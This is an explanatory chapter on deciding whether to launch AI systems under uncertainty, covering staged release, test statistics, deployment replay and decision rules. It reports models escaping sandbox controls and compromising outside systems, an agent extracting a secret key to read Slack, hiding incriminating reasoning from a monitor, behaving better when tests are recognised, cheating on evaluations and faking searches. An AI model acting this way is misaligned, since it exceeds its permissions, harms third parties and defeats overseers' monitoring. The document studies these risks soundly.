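# Launch decisions for AI systems under uncertainty

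## The decision to launch: options, errors and a worked example

The launch decision is whether, when and to whom an organisation releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system it has built. The organisation has to decide before anyone knows how the system will behave in ordinary use, because tests miss some flaws and users will bring requests and tools that no tester tried. Regulators who approve medicines and oil companies that drill test wells face similar choices, and most of the theory for making them comes from economics and statistics. AI developers face the choice several times a year. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra and called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the latter fell short on safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

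### The options and who chooses

In a full launch, the organisation releases the system to everyone now. In a staged launch, it releases the system to a limited group and monitors what happens, usually planning to widen the group later. In a hold, it delays release until it has learned or fixed something. If it cancels, it abandons the system, though the developers may apply what they learned to the next one.

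GPT-6 Astra went from a hold to something close to a full launch in about four weeks. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, the higher of two danger levels in the company's policy. OpenAI would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era,"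 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a handful of partners were to get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to Fortune (2026). One model can therefore be in full launch for office work and in a staged launch for hacking, because an organisation often decides whether to release a particular ability to a particular group of users.

At OpenAI, the people who assess a model's safety do not make the final decision on releasing it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. When it revised the policy, OpenAI explained that the group may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. Other developers' arrangements differ in detail, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,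 a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features such policies share.

Leadership is also responsible for revenue, and Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of it. This mix of duties is hard to avoid, because somebody has to weigh safety against the benefits of release, but it means that much depends on how tightly the written policy constrains leadership. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has a firm rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. However, the document gives no probability for "acceptable". An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a similar criticism of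 the older policy, whose sections on safeguards give no level of assurance and so, in the commentator's view, commit the company to little.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scheme from existing standards in which an organisation should decide how much risk is acceptable when it plans its risk management, before it considers any particular system. The level of risk an organisation says it will accept is its stated risk tolerance. Its revealed risk tolerance is the level implied by its past decisions, which can differ from the stated level even if nobody has lied.

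### Internal use is already deployment

Developers use a model long before any customer does. They test it, write code with it and use it to help with research, often giving it access to the company's own systems, and a flaw can do harm during this internal use too. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI lists internal deployment as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring.

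Internal use of an AI system can also harm outsiders, even without a public release. In 2026 OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see everything its models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI stated that Astra was not involved.

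OpenAI responded by pausing the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

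Holding a launch protects outside users from the product, but it doesn't remove any risk from running the model in-house. To remove that risk too, the organisation has to stop using the model internally, which is a separate and often more painful decision.

### The two errors

Suppose, for simplicity, that a system either has a serious flaw or is sound. A wrong launch means releasing a flawed system. A wrong hold means holding back a sound one, which loses the good it would have done. Both terms describe outcomes. A careful team with good evidence will sometimes make either error, and a reckless team can get lucky, so a wrong launch does not by itself prove that the decision was bad.

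Much of the harm from a wrong launch falls on people who had no say in it. Users may lose money or data, and the damage can reach third parties, as it reached Hugging Face from a test. The developer pays for repairs and lawsuits and loses trust, but its share of the loss is bound to be small for the worst outcomes, since no company can make up for mass deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

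When a developer wrongly holds back a system, it loses sales and everyone else loses the system's benefits. Some of those benefits fade with time. OpenAI argues that AI can now give network defenders an advantage over attackers, but only for a brief period. If so, a defensive tool that arrives late may be worth much less than the same tool now. OpenAI sells such tools, so its argument should be discounted somewhat, but the point about timing applies to any benefit that fades.

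Precautions short of holding a launch also burden users and developers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such mistakes can block security researchers' honest work. OpenAI also said that its new monitoring adds overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors, and that securing its research environments had brought great cost and delay.

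Developers tend to discover eventually that a launch was a mistake, but they seldom discover that a hold was, because they can't observe what would have happened if they had released the system.

### Risk, ambiguity and releases that cannot be undone

The failure probability, p, is the probability, judged at the time of the decision, that the system has a serious flaw. It differs from the share of tasks that go wrong, because a sound system may fail at one task in a hundred without doing lasting damage, and a flawed one may work perfectly for months before deleting a customer's records.

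Anyone can calculate the odds at a roulette table, but an organisation with a new AI system may be able to defend only a range for p. This uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity. The distinction goes back to 1921, when the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each argued that some uncertainty cannot be measured. Knight wanted to keep the word "risk" for the kind that can. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, treats the difference as one of degree. If we know that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2%, we are close to ordinary risk, but if we know only that it lies between 1% and 99%, we are close to knowing nothing.

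On a standard view in economics, which Sunstein rejects, ambiguity is not real because a person can always come up with a probability, for instance by considering which bets to take. The disagreement is over whether such a number deserves any weight. Sunstein quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who pointed out that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Estimating p for a launch decision is far less hopeless, since test results and the record of earlier models constrain it. But two of Sunstein's reasons why probabilities can fail us, novel events and systems whose parts interact in ways no one can foresee, apply fairly well to the release of a new model.

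One way people cope with uncertainty, according to Keynes, is to assume that the future will resemble the present. They might reason that because earlier technologies did no terrible harm, this one won't either. Keynes thought such techniques were liable to fail just when we know least. Waiting may help, because new information can turn ambiguity into something closer to measurable risk. But delay has its own drawbacks, and Sunstein notes that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes those drawbacks hard to calculate.

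Under ignorance, which is worse than ambiguity, the organisation cannot even list the ways the system might do harm. If it builds its range for p only from the kinds of flaw it has thought of, the range will be too low, and the organisation will not be able to tell this from the range itself.

The stakes also depend on whether the organisation can undo the release. Many commercial models run as a hosted service, where the model stays on computers that the developer controls and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten a filter quickly or switch the model off. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, anyone can copy the file, run it on private hardware and train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft of the weights has much the same effect without a decision to release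 them, which helps explain why OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, monitoring and controls such as approval by more than one person.

Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Withdrawing the model stops further harm, but it does not recover stolen data, and it disrupts customers who have arranged their work around the model.

### An example with numbers

An invented company has built an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and plans to run it as a hosted service. The company does not know whether the agent is sound or seriously flawed. The table gives invented payoffs for each option, in millions of dollars relative to holding.

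| Option | Agent is sound | Agent is seriously flawed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full launch | +20 | −200 |
| Staged launch | +8 | −15 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the bottom row are a convention and do not mean that holding is free or safe. If the company keeps using the agent in-house under all three options, the risk from that use is the same in every row and does not affect the comparison. The cost of a wrong hold therefore appears as a missed gain, the 20 million that a full launch of a sound agent would have brought. Cancelling has no row because it differs from a hold only in what the company might do later.

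A staged launch of a sound agent brings in 8 million instead of 20 million because fewer customers have it. If the agent is flawed, the loss is 15 million instead of 200 million, because the flaw reaches few people and the company is watching closely and can withdraw the agent early. If the company had planned to publish the weights, the middle row would make little sense, since nobody can confine a freely copied file to a limited group. The figures for the staged launch leave out the value of anything the company learns from it.

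The payoffs are totals for everyone affected, including customers and bystanders. A company that counted only its own gains and losses would probably put the loss from a full launch of a flawed agent at less than 200 million. It would then find launching more attractive, but only because other people would bear the rest of the loss.

The company's working estimate of p is 5%, and the range it can defend runs from 2% to 15%. The midpoint of that range, 8.5%, would be no more neutral than the company's own estimate. Using it would amount to treating every value in the range as equally likely, and having no reason to favour one value over another is not evidence that they are equally likely. This assumption is a version of what philosophers call the Principle of Insufficient Reason, which Sunstein regards as essentially arbitrary.

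## Estimating how likely and how harmful a failure would be

The invented company could not have directly measured its 5% for p or its $200 million loss from a wrong launch. Tests only count failures on particular tasks, and the loss depends on events that have not happened. Estimating a probability and a loss from test counts requires a series of assumptions, which introduce much of the error.

### What a clean test run rules out

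Suppose the agent completes 300 test tasks without a failure. Its true failure rate per task, f, may still be above zero. If tasks fail independently of one another, the chance that n tasks in a row succeed is (1 − f)^n. By convention, statisticians take as the upper limit the value of f at which a clean run would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the 95% upper limit on f after n tests with no failures is about 3/n.

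For 300 clean tests the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, the company cannot exclude 10,000 failures a day. It would need 3 million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

The true failure rate is probably below the upper limit. A common way to get a central estimate when no test has failed is to add half a failure to the count and one to the number of tests. That gives 0.5/301, or about 0.17%, which would still mean about 1,700 failures a day.

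The limit is also valid only if the tests are independent, and testers often write several versions of the same task. If the 300 tests consist of 30 situations in ten versions each, and the agent handles all versions of a situation alike, the company has in effect run 30 tests and the limit is about 10%.

### From a failure rate to p

To turn the clean run into a value for p, the company has to judge how likely a serious flaw was before testing, and how often a flawed agent would fail. Say that the record of earlier models suggests a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and that a sound agent always passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

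p = 0.2 × m / (0.2 × m + 0.8)

where m is the chance that a flawed agent passes all the tests. For 300 independent tests, m is (1 − f)^300, with f now the failure rate of a flawed agent.

| A flawed agent fails on | Chance that it passes 300 tests | p after a clean run |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 task in 120 | 8% | 2% |
| 1 task in 190 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 task in 840 | 70% | 15% |
| 1 task in 100,000 | 99.7% | 20% |

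The first three rows reproduce the company's range and its working estimate. The same clean run is compatible with quite different values of p, depending on how rarely a flaw causes a failure. In the bottom row, the company has learned almost nothing from the tests. Yet an agent that deletes a customer's records once in 100,000 tasks would do so ten times a day if it handled a million tasks a day. The company needs other evidence about flaws this rare to defend 15% as the top of its range.

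### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

The 3/n limit uses only the fact that each test passed and ignores how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to use that information. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. The paper calls a prompt's chance of producing a bad answer its elicitation probability. Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If users send 100,000 prompts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

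Their method estimates the elicitation probability of each test prompt and keeps the ten highest. Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that −ln(−ln q(n)) should rise roughly linearly with ln n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in use.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve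 to all the test prompts instead of a line to the worst ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. For a launch decision, that difference probably matters more than the average error, because underestimating the risk makes a wrong launch more likely.

They also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by giving a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model with real tools may act differently from how it answers such questions.

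The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test sample. Forecasting behavior over a billion queries from a thousand tests would extend the line by another factor of a thousand, where nobody has checked it. The researchers also drew test prompts and deployment prompts from the same source, but in a real deployment attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

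### Replaying real conversations

Testers often deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. Failure rates on such prompts help to compare models, but they don't measure how often ordinary users will meet a failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the five steps by which OpenAI tries to estimate that rate before release.

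1. Draw a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model, along with the conversation before each message, and strip out identifying details.
2. Remove the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write the reply instead.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
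5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real traffic and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and froze the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. They had updated the procedure after the model's release, so the forecasts did not strictly come before the launch.

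The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the GPT-5 series, there were 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also yielded a prediction. The replay got the direction right in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts got it right in 7, little better than chance. The replay's forecasts were often reasonable in size too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

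On GPT-5.4, though, the replay scored no better on average than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, which takes far less work. Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which favours any method that predicts no change. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay's prediction was closer in 8. Developers most need to know about these changes before a launch, so the replay still seems worth running.

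Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attributed this mainly to differences between the replay and the live product, and calculated that with a perfect copy of the live environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy, whereas they cannot know in advance what users will ask. Until the copy improves, developers who rely on these forecasts are still exposed to the larger errors.

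OpenAI used a version of the method in its launch assessment for GPT-5.4. The safety report for that launch, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million. OpenAI expected fewer in practice because the estimate ignored the other safeguards around the model, and it used the figures mainly to detect large increases. An estimate of harm would also need the share of those violations that hurt somebody.

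The replay cannot measure very rare behaviour. In these experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, behaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur almost five times a day.

A company launching its first product has no past traffic to replay. It could replay public data instead, but the results would be less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat consists of chats, so it would be even less accurate for the invented company's agent.

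### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and services that keep changing. Developers also can't safely run an unreleased agent on live systems, since it might cause the damage they are trying to predict. OpenAI instead uses a second language model to simulate plausible tool responses, and gives that model a copy of the original code to consult.

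For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It generated a new final turn for each task with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

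Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra did worse than Sol on one kind of behaviour, searching for credentials.

Neither model received a level 4 flag. By the 3/n limit, zero flags in 54,218 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 55 per million, even if the monitor catches every case.

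The monitor judges misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could reflect misalignment that was harder for the monitor to detect. The size of this effect is unknown, which makes the comparison between the models less reliable than it appears from the counts.

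The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company presents the result as evidence about internal use more than about customer use. OpenAI's updates to the card, as logged up to 29 September 2026, do not compare this forecast with Astra's behaviour after launch. For now, GPT-5.4 is the better guide to how far such forecasts can be trusted.

### When the model recognises the test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. If it recognises some tests and behaves better in them, the measured failure rate will be too low. If the model recognises a fraction a of the tests and never misbehaves in those, the measured rate is (1 − a) times the true rate. The true rate is then twice the measured rate if the model recognises half the tests, and a hundred times the measured rate if it recognises 99% of them.

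Conventional tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled about 99% or more of the transcripts from every conventional test set as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, so on this measure the replayed conversations were as natural as the real ones.

Astra's replay was less convincing. The table shows how often, according to OpenAI, models' written reasoning contained signs that they knew they were being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the tests for deception and sabotage. OpenAI and Apollo measured separately, so small differences between their figures mean little.

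| Model | Setting | Runs with written signs of awareness |
|---|---|---:|
| Several models | Original Codex traffic | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed Codex tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed Codex tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

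OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's advantage over Sol by dropping every replayed task in which either model showed signs of it. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but the check can't detect a model that recognises a test without writing that it does.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them. A flawed model passes more tests if it recognises them. If recognising them raised its chance of passing from 20% to 70%, the invented company's p would be 15% instead of 5% after the same test results.

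Newer models seem to recognise tests more often or react to them more strongly. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In the same month, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described an experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

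Tests can also overstate the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often considered that the setting might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. But a model can be wrong about this. In earlier incidents, other developers' models dismissed parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. The Institute had not settled how far this belief influenced Astra, so an organisation should widen its estimated range in both directions instead of applying a fixed correction.

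### Estimating severity without a record of harm

Replays and tests can at best estimate how often a failure occurs. Filling in the payoff table also requires an estimate of the loss, and there is usually no record of a new system's worst failures to base one on. OpenAI's severity levels rank failures but don't specify how many level 3 actions would be as bad as one level 4 action.

A risk model breaks the path from flaw to harm into steps, each with its own estimate. Ziosi and colleagues describe recent proposals to adapt such methods from nuclear power and aviation, but find that developers of the most advanced AI have so far made limited use of established risk methods. The invented company could estimate the harm from a serious flaw as follows. A full launch reaches 20,000 customers, and the flaw harms an average of 10% of them before the company withdraws the agent. Each harmed customer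 and the affected bystanders together lose $100,000, so the expected loss from the flaw is $200 million. A staged launch reaches 2,000 customers, and closer monitoring holds the harmed share to 7.5%, so the expected loss is $15 million.

The company knows the number of customers fairly well, but it has to ask experts about the other two figures. In good expert elicitation, the organiser first defines each quantity precisely enough that everyone answers the same question. Each expert then works alone to give a low, a central and a high value, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. The organiser can add questions with known answers to see whose ranges tend to contain the truth. The experts compare reasons and revise their values only after they have all answered.

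The way the organiser combines experts' estimates can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 20%. The median is 1%, but the average is almost 5%, mostly because of the 20% estimate. The expert who gave it may be badly calibrated, or may be the only one who knows how the failure would happen. The organisation should find out which before it picks a number, and it should keep the individual estimates on file.

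Ranges widen quickly when a model multiplies uncertain steps. Suppose the experts put the harmed share between 3% and 25% and the loss per harmed customer between $20,000 and $300,000. The total loss is $12 million if both values are at their lowest and $1.5 billion if both are at their highest. Either combination is unlikely if the two quantities are independent. If each range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given multiple as too low, the total loss has about a 90% chance of falling between $25 million and $750 million. The top of that range is still 30 times the bottom, compared with seven and a half times for p. With four or five uncertain steps, as in a model of a cyberattack, the top could easily be several hundred times the bottom.

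Severity also depends on what a system can do, which can be hard to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, for instance to uncover hidden answers, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. An expert estimating how much damage such a model could do would have to rely on an uncertain measure of its skill.

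### Reporting the estimate

People deciding on a launch need a central estimate, a range, and a plain statement of what the range leaves out. For example, Astra's 34 flags give a central estimate of 0.063% of tasks, with a standard 95% range of about 0.043% to 0.088%. That range covers only the chance variation in which tasks OpenAI sampled. If the forecast were as far off as the one for calculator hacking, the true rate would be about 1.3%. An organisation that has scored its earlier forecasts can report a second range based on their actual errors, which will usually reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

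The report should say whether its central loss figure is an average or a typical case. The company's $200 million is an average, pulled up by a few very expensive outcomes. The typical loss in the same model is nearer $130 million. Using that figure in the payoff table would understate the cost of a wrong launch by about a third.

It also helps to state what the tests could have detected. Before checking GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Readers can check a prediction like this, and they can see that it doesn't cover rarer behaviour.

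The invented company would report its central figure for p along with the range, and the launch rule would determine whether the central figure or the upper end must meet the threshold. The company would also state that the range assumes a 20% chance of a flaw before testing and relies on its own estimate of how many flawed agents its tests would miss. The range doesn't account for kinds of flaw that nobody thought to test for, or for changes in what customers ask the agent to do once they discover what it can do.

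## Choosing by expected value or by the worst case

The invented company now has a payoff table, a central estimate of 5% for p and a range of 2% to 15%. It still needs a decision rule, because the same figures lead to a full launch under one well-known rule, a hold under another and a staged launch under two more.

### The rules and their results

Let u(a, s) be the payoff, in millions of dollars, of option a if the agent is in state s (sound or seriously flawed).

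The expected-value rule grew out of seventeenth-century work on gambling. It selects the option with the highest value of

Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability of state s and the sum covers every state. With p at 5%, a full launch is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9. A staged launch is worth 6.85 and a hold 0, so the company launches fully. It shouldn't feel very sure of this answer. If p were 7%, well inside the company's range, the staged launch would win by 6.4 to 4.6.

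Maximin uses no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s by treating a decision as a game against nature, in which nature always makes the most damaging move. The company finds the worst payoff of each option and selects the option for which this is highest:

max over a of [min over s of u(a, s)]

The worst payoffs are −200 for the full launch, −15 for the staged launch and 0 for the hold, so the company holds.

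In 1951 Leonard Savage, also a statistician, proposed comparing each outcome with the best that the decision-maker could have achieved in the same state. The difference is the regret:

regret(a, s) = (best payoff available in state s) − u(a, s)

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the agent is sound, the best choice is a full launch, and the regrets are 0 for the full launch, 12 for the staged launch and 20 for the hold. If it is flawed, the best choice is to hold, and the regrets are 200, 15 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 200, 15 and 20, so the company chooses the staged launch.

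The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested, also in 1951, that people could weigh the worst case against the best. With a weight α between 0 and 1, the score of an option is

α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff)

In the company's table, this rule gives the same results as expected value with α in place of p. The company launches fully if α is below about 6%, stages the launch if it is between 6% and 35%, and holds if it is higher. But unlike p, α reflects the company's attitude rather than its belief about the agent, so a company that gives the two cases equal weight acts as if the agent had a 50% chance of a serious flaw, regardless of its test results.

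Maxmin expected value, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, uses a range of probabilities. It can explain a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg had published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the same colours. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix whichever colour wins. No single probability accounts for this, because it would have to put both red and black below 50% in the unknown urn. A person who considers a range of mixes, and judges each bet by the least favourable one, would bet in exactly this way. If C is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker can defend, the rule is

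max over a of [min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(a, s)]

Both kinds of launch become less attractive as p rises, so the company evaluates them at 15%, the top of its range. At that value, the full launch is worth −13, the staged launch 4.55 and the hold 0, so the company chooses the staged launch. If the lowest upper limit it could defend were 40%, the values would be −68, −1.2 and 0, and it would hold.

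| Rule | Full launch | Staged launch | Hold | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Expected value, p = 5% | 9 | 6.85 | 0 | Full launch |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −200 | −15 | 0 | Hold |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 200 | 15 | 20 | Staged launch |
| Maxmin expected value, 2% to 15% | −13 | 4.55 | 0 | Staged launch |
| Maxmin expected value, 2% to 40% | −68 | −1.2 | 0 | Hold |

Maxmin expected value is the same as expected value when the probability range is a single number, and the same as maximin when the range runs from 0 to 100%. A company can also combine it with Hurwicz's idea by weighing the best expected value in the range against the worst. With equal weights, the full launch scores 1.3 and the staged launch about 6, so the company would still launch in stages.

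### Objections to maximin

Maximin does not account for how much the company gives up for safety. Suppose that a full launch of a sound agent would bring in 20,000 ($20 billion) instead of 20. The worst payoffs have not changed, so the company still holds. Yet the expected value of a full launch is now 18,990, and it would still be positive if p were 98%.

The economist John Harsanyi raised this kind of objection in 1975 against the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to support a theory of justice. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* argued that the rule leads to absurd decisions. In the best-known example, someone must turn down a good job in Chicago for a dull, badly paid one in New York, because getting to Chicago means taking a plane that might crash.

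A defender of maximin can answer that we know roughly how often planes crash, and that Rawls recommended the rule only where such knowledge is missing or very insecure. Sunstein gives a similar answer to economists who complain that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. He thinks the complaint assumes that people always have probabilities to work with, which is the point in dispute. But he concedes that the complaint can succeed when people know some bounds, for instance that a terrible outcome has a probability between 0.02% and 0.05%. The invented company can defend an upper limit of 15%, so Harsanyi's objection mostly applies to it.

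Maximin is also sensitive to which states the company lists. Suppose someone points out that criminals may attack the customers this year, and that the agent would stop the attack. In that state, holding loses 30, while both launches have the same payoffs as if the agent were sound. The worst payoff of holding is now −30, against −15 for the staged launch, so under maximin the company chooses the staged launch, even though it has learned nothing about how likely the attack is. An attack with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would lower the expected value of holding by only 0.03.

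The extra state also exposes a problem with the payoff table. The table gives payoffs relative to holding, so the entries for the attack should be 50, 38 and 0, and with those entries maximin would again select holding. Expected value and minimax regret give the same answer whether or not payoffs are measured relative to holding, because they depend only on the differences between options within a state. Maximin compares outcomes across states, so a company that uses it has to estimate how well off people would end up, which is harder than estimating how much a launch would change things.

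Minimax regret avoids Harsanyi's objection. If a full launch of a sound system brings in 20,000, the largest possible regret is 20,000 for holding and only 200 for a full launch, so the company launches. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke preferred this rule to maximin as an account of precaution partly because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

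The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson disagreed, using the example of a dying lake. Treating the lake would harm animals that drink from it, a loss of 5, and the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. The treatment may save the lake, fail, or prove unnecessary because the lake would have recovered anyway. If it fails, both losses occur, for a total of 17. This is the worst possible outcome, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But the largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson is probably right that leaving the lake alone is more cautious, but it is less clear that this caution is worth the chance of losing a lake that the treatment would have saved.

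Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Say the company could also rebuild the agent. The payoff would be -30 if the agent was sound and 6 if it was flawed, because rebuilding would remove the flaw from the copy that the company uses in-house. Rebuilding has a largest regret of 50, so the company rejects it. But the best payoff with a flawed agent is now 6 instead of 0, which raises the largest regret of the staged launch from 15 to 21. A hold still has a largest regret of 20, so the company switches from staging to holding. Someone could therefore steer the decision by adding options to the list before a launch meeting.

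### Arguments for guarding against the worst case

An old tradition in decision theory, which *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* traces to the maxim "Live to fight another day", gives priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. Part of its appeal is that a ruinous loss ends the series of decisions, so later gains can't offset it. This weakens a common defense of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many decisions. A company that makes 20 launches, each with a 5% chance of a flaw that would destroy it, has a 36% chance of surviving them all, and with 50 launches the chance falls to 8%.

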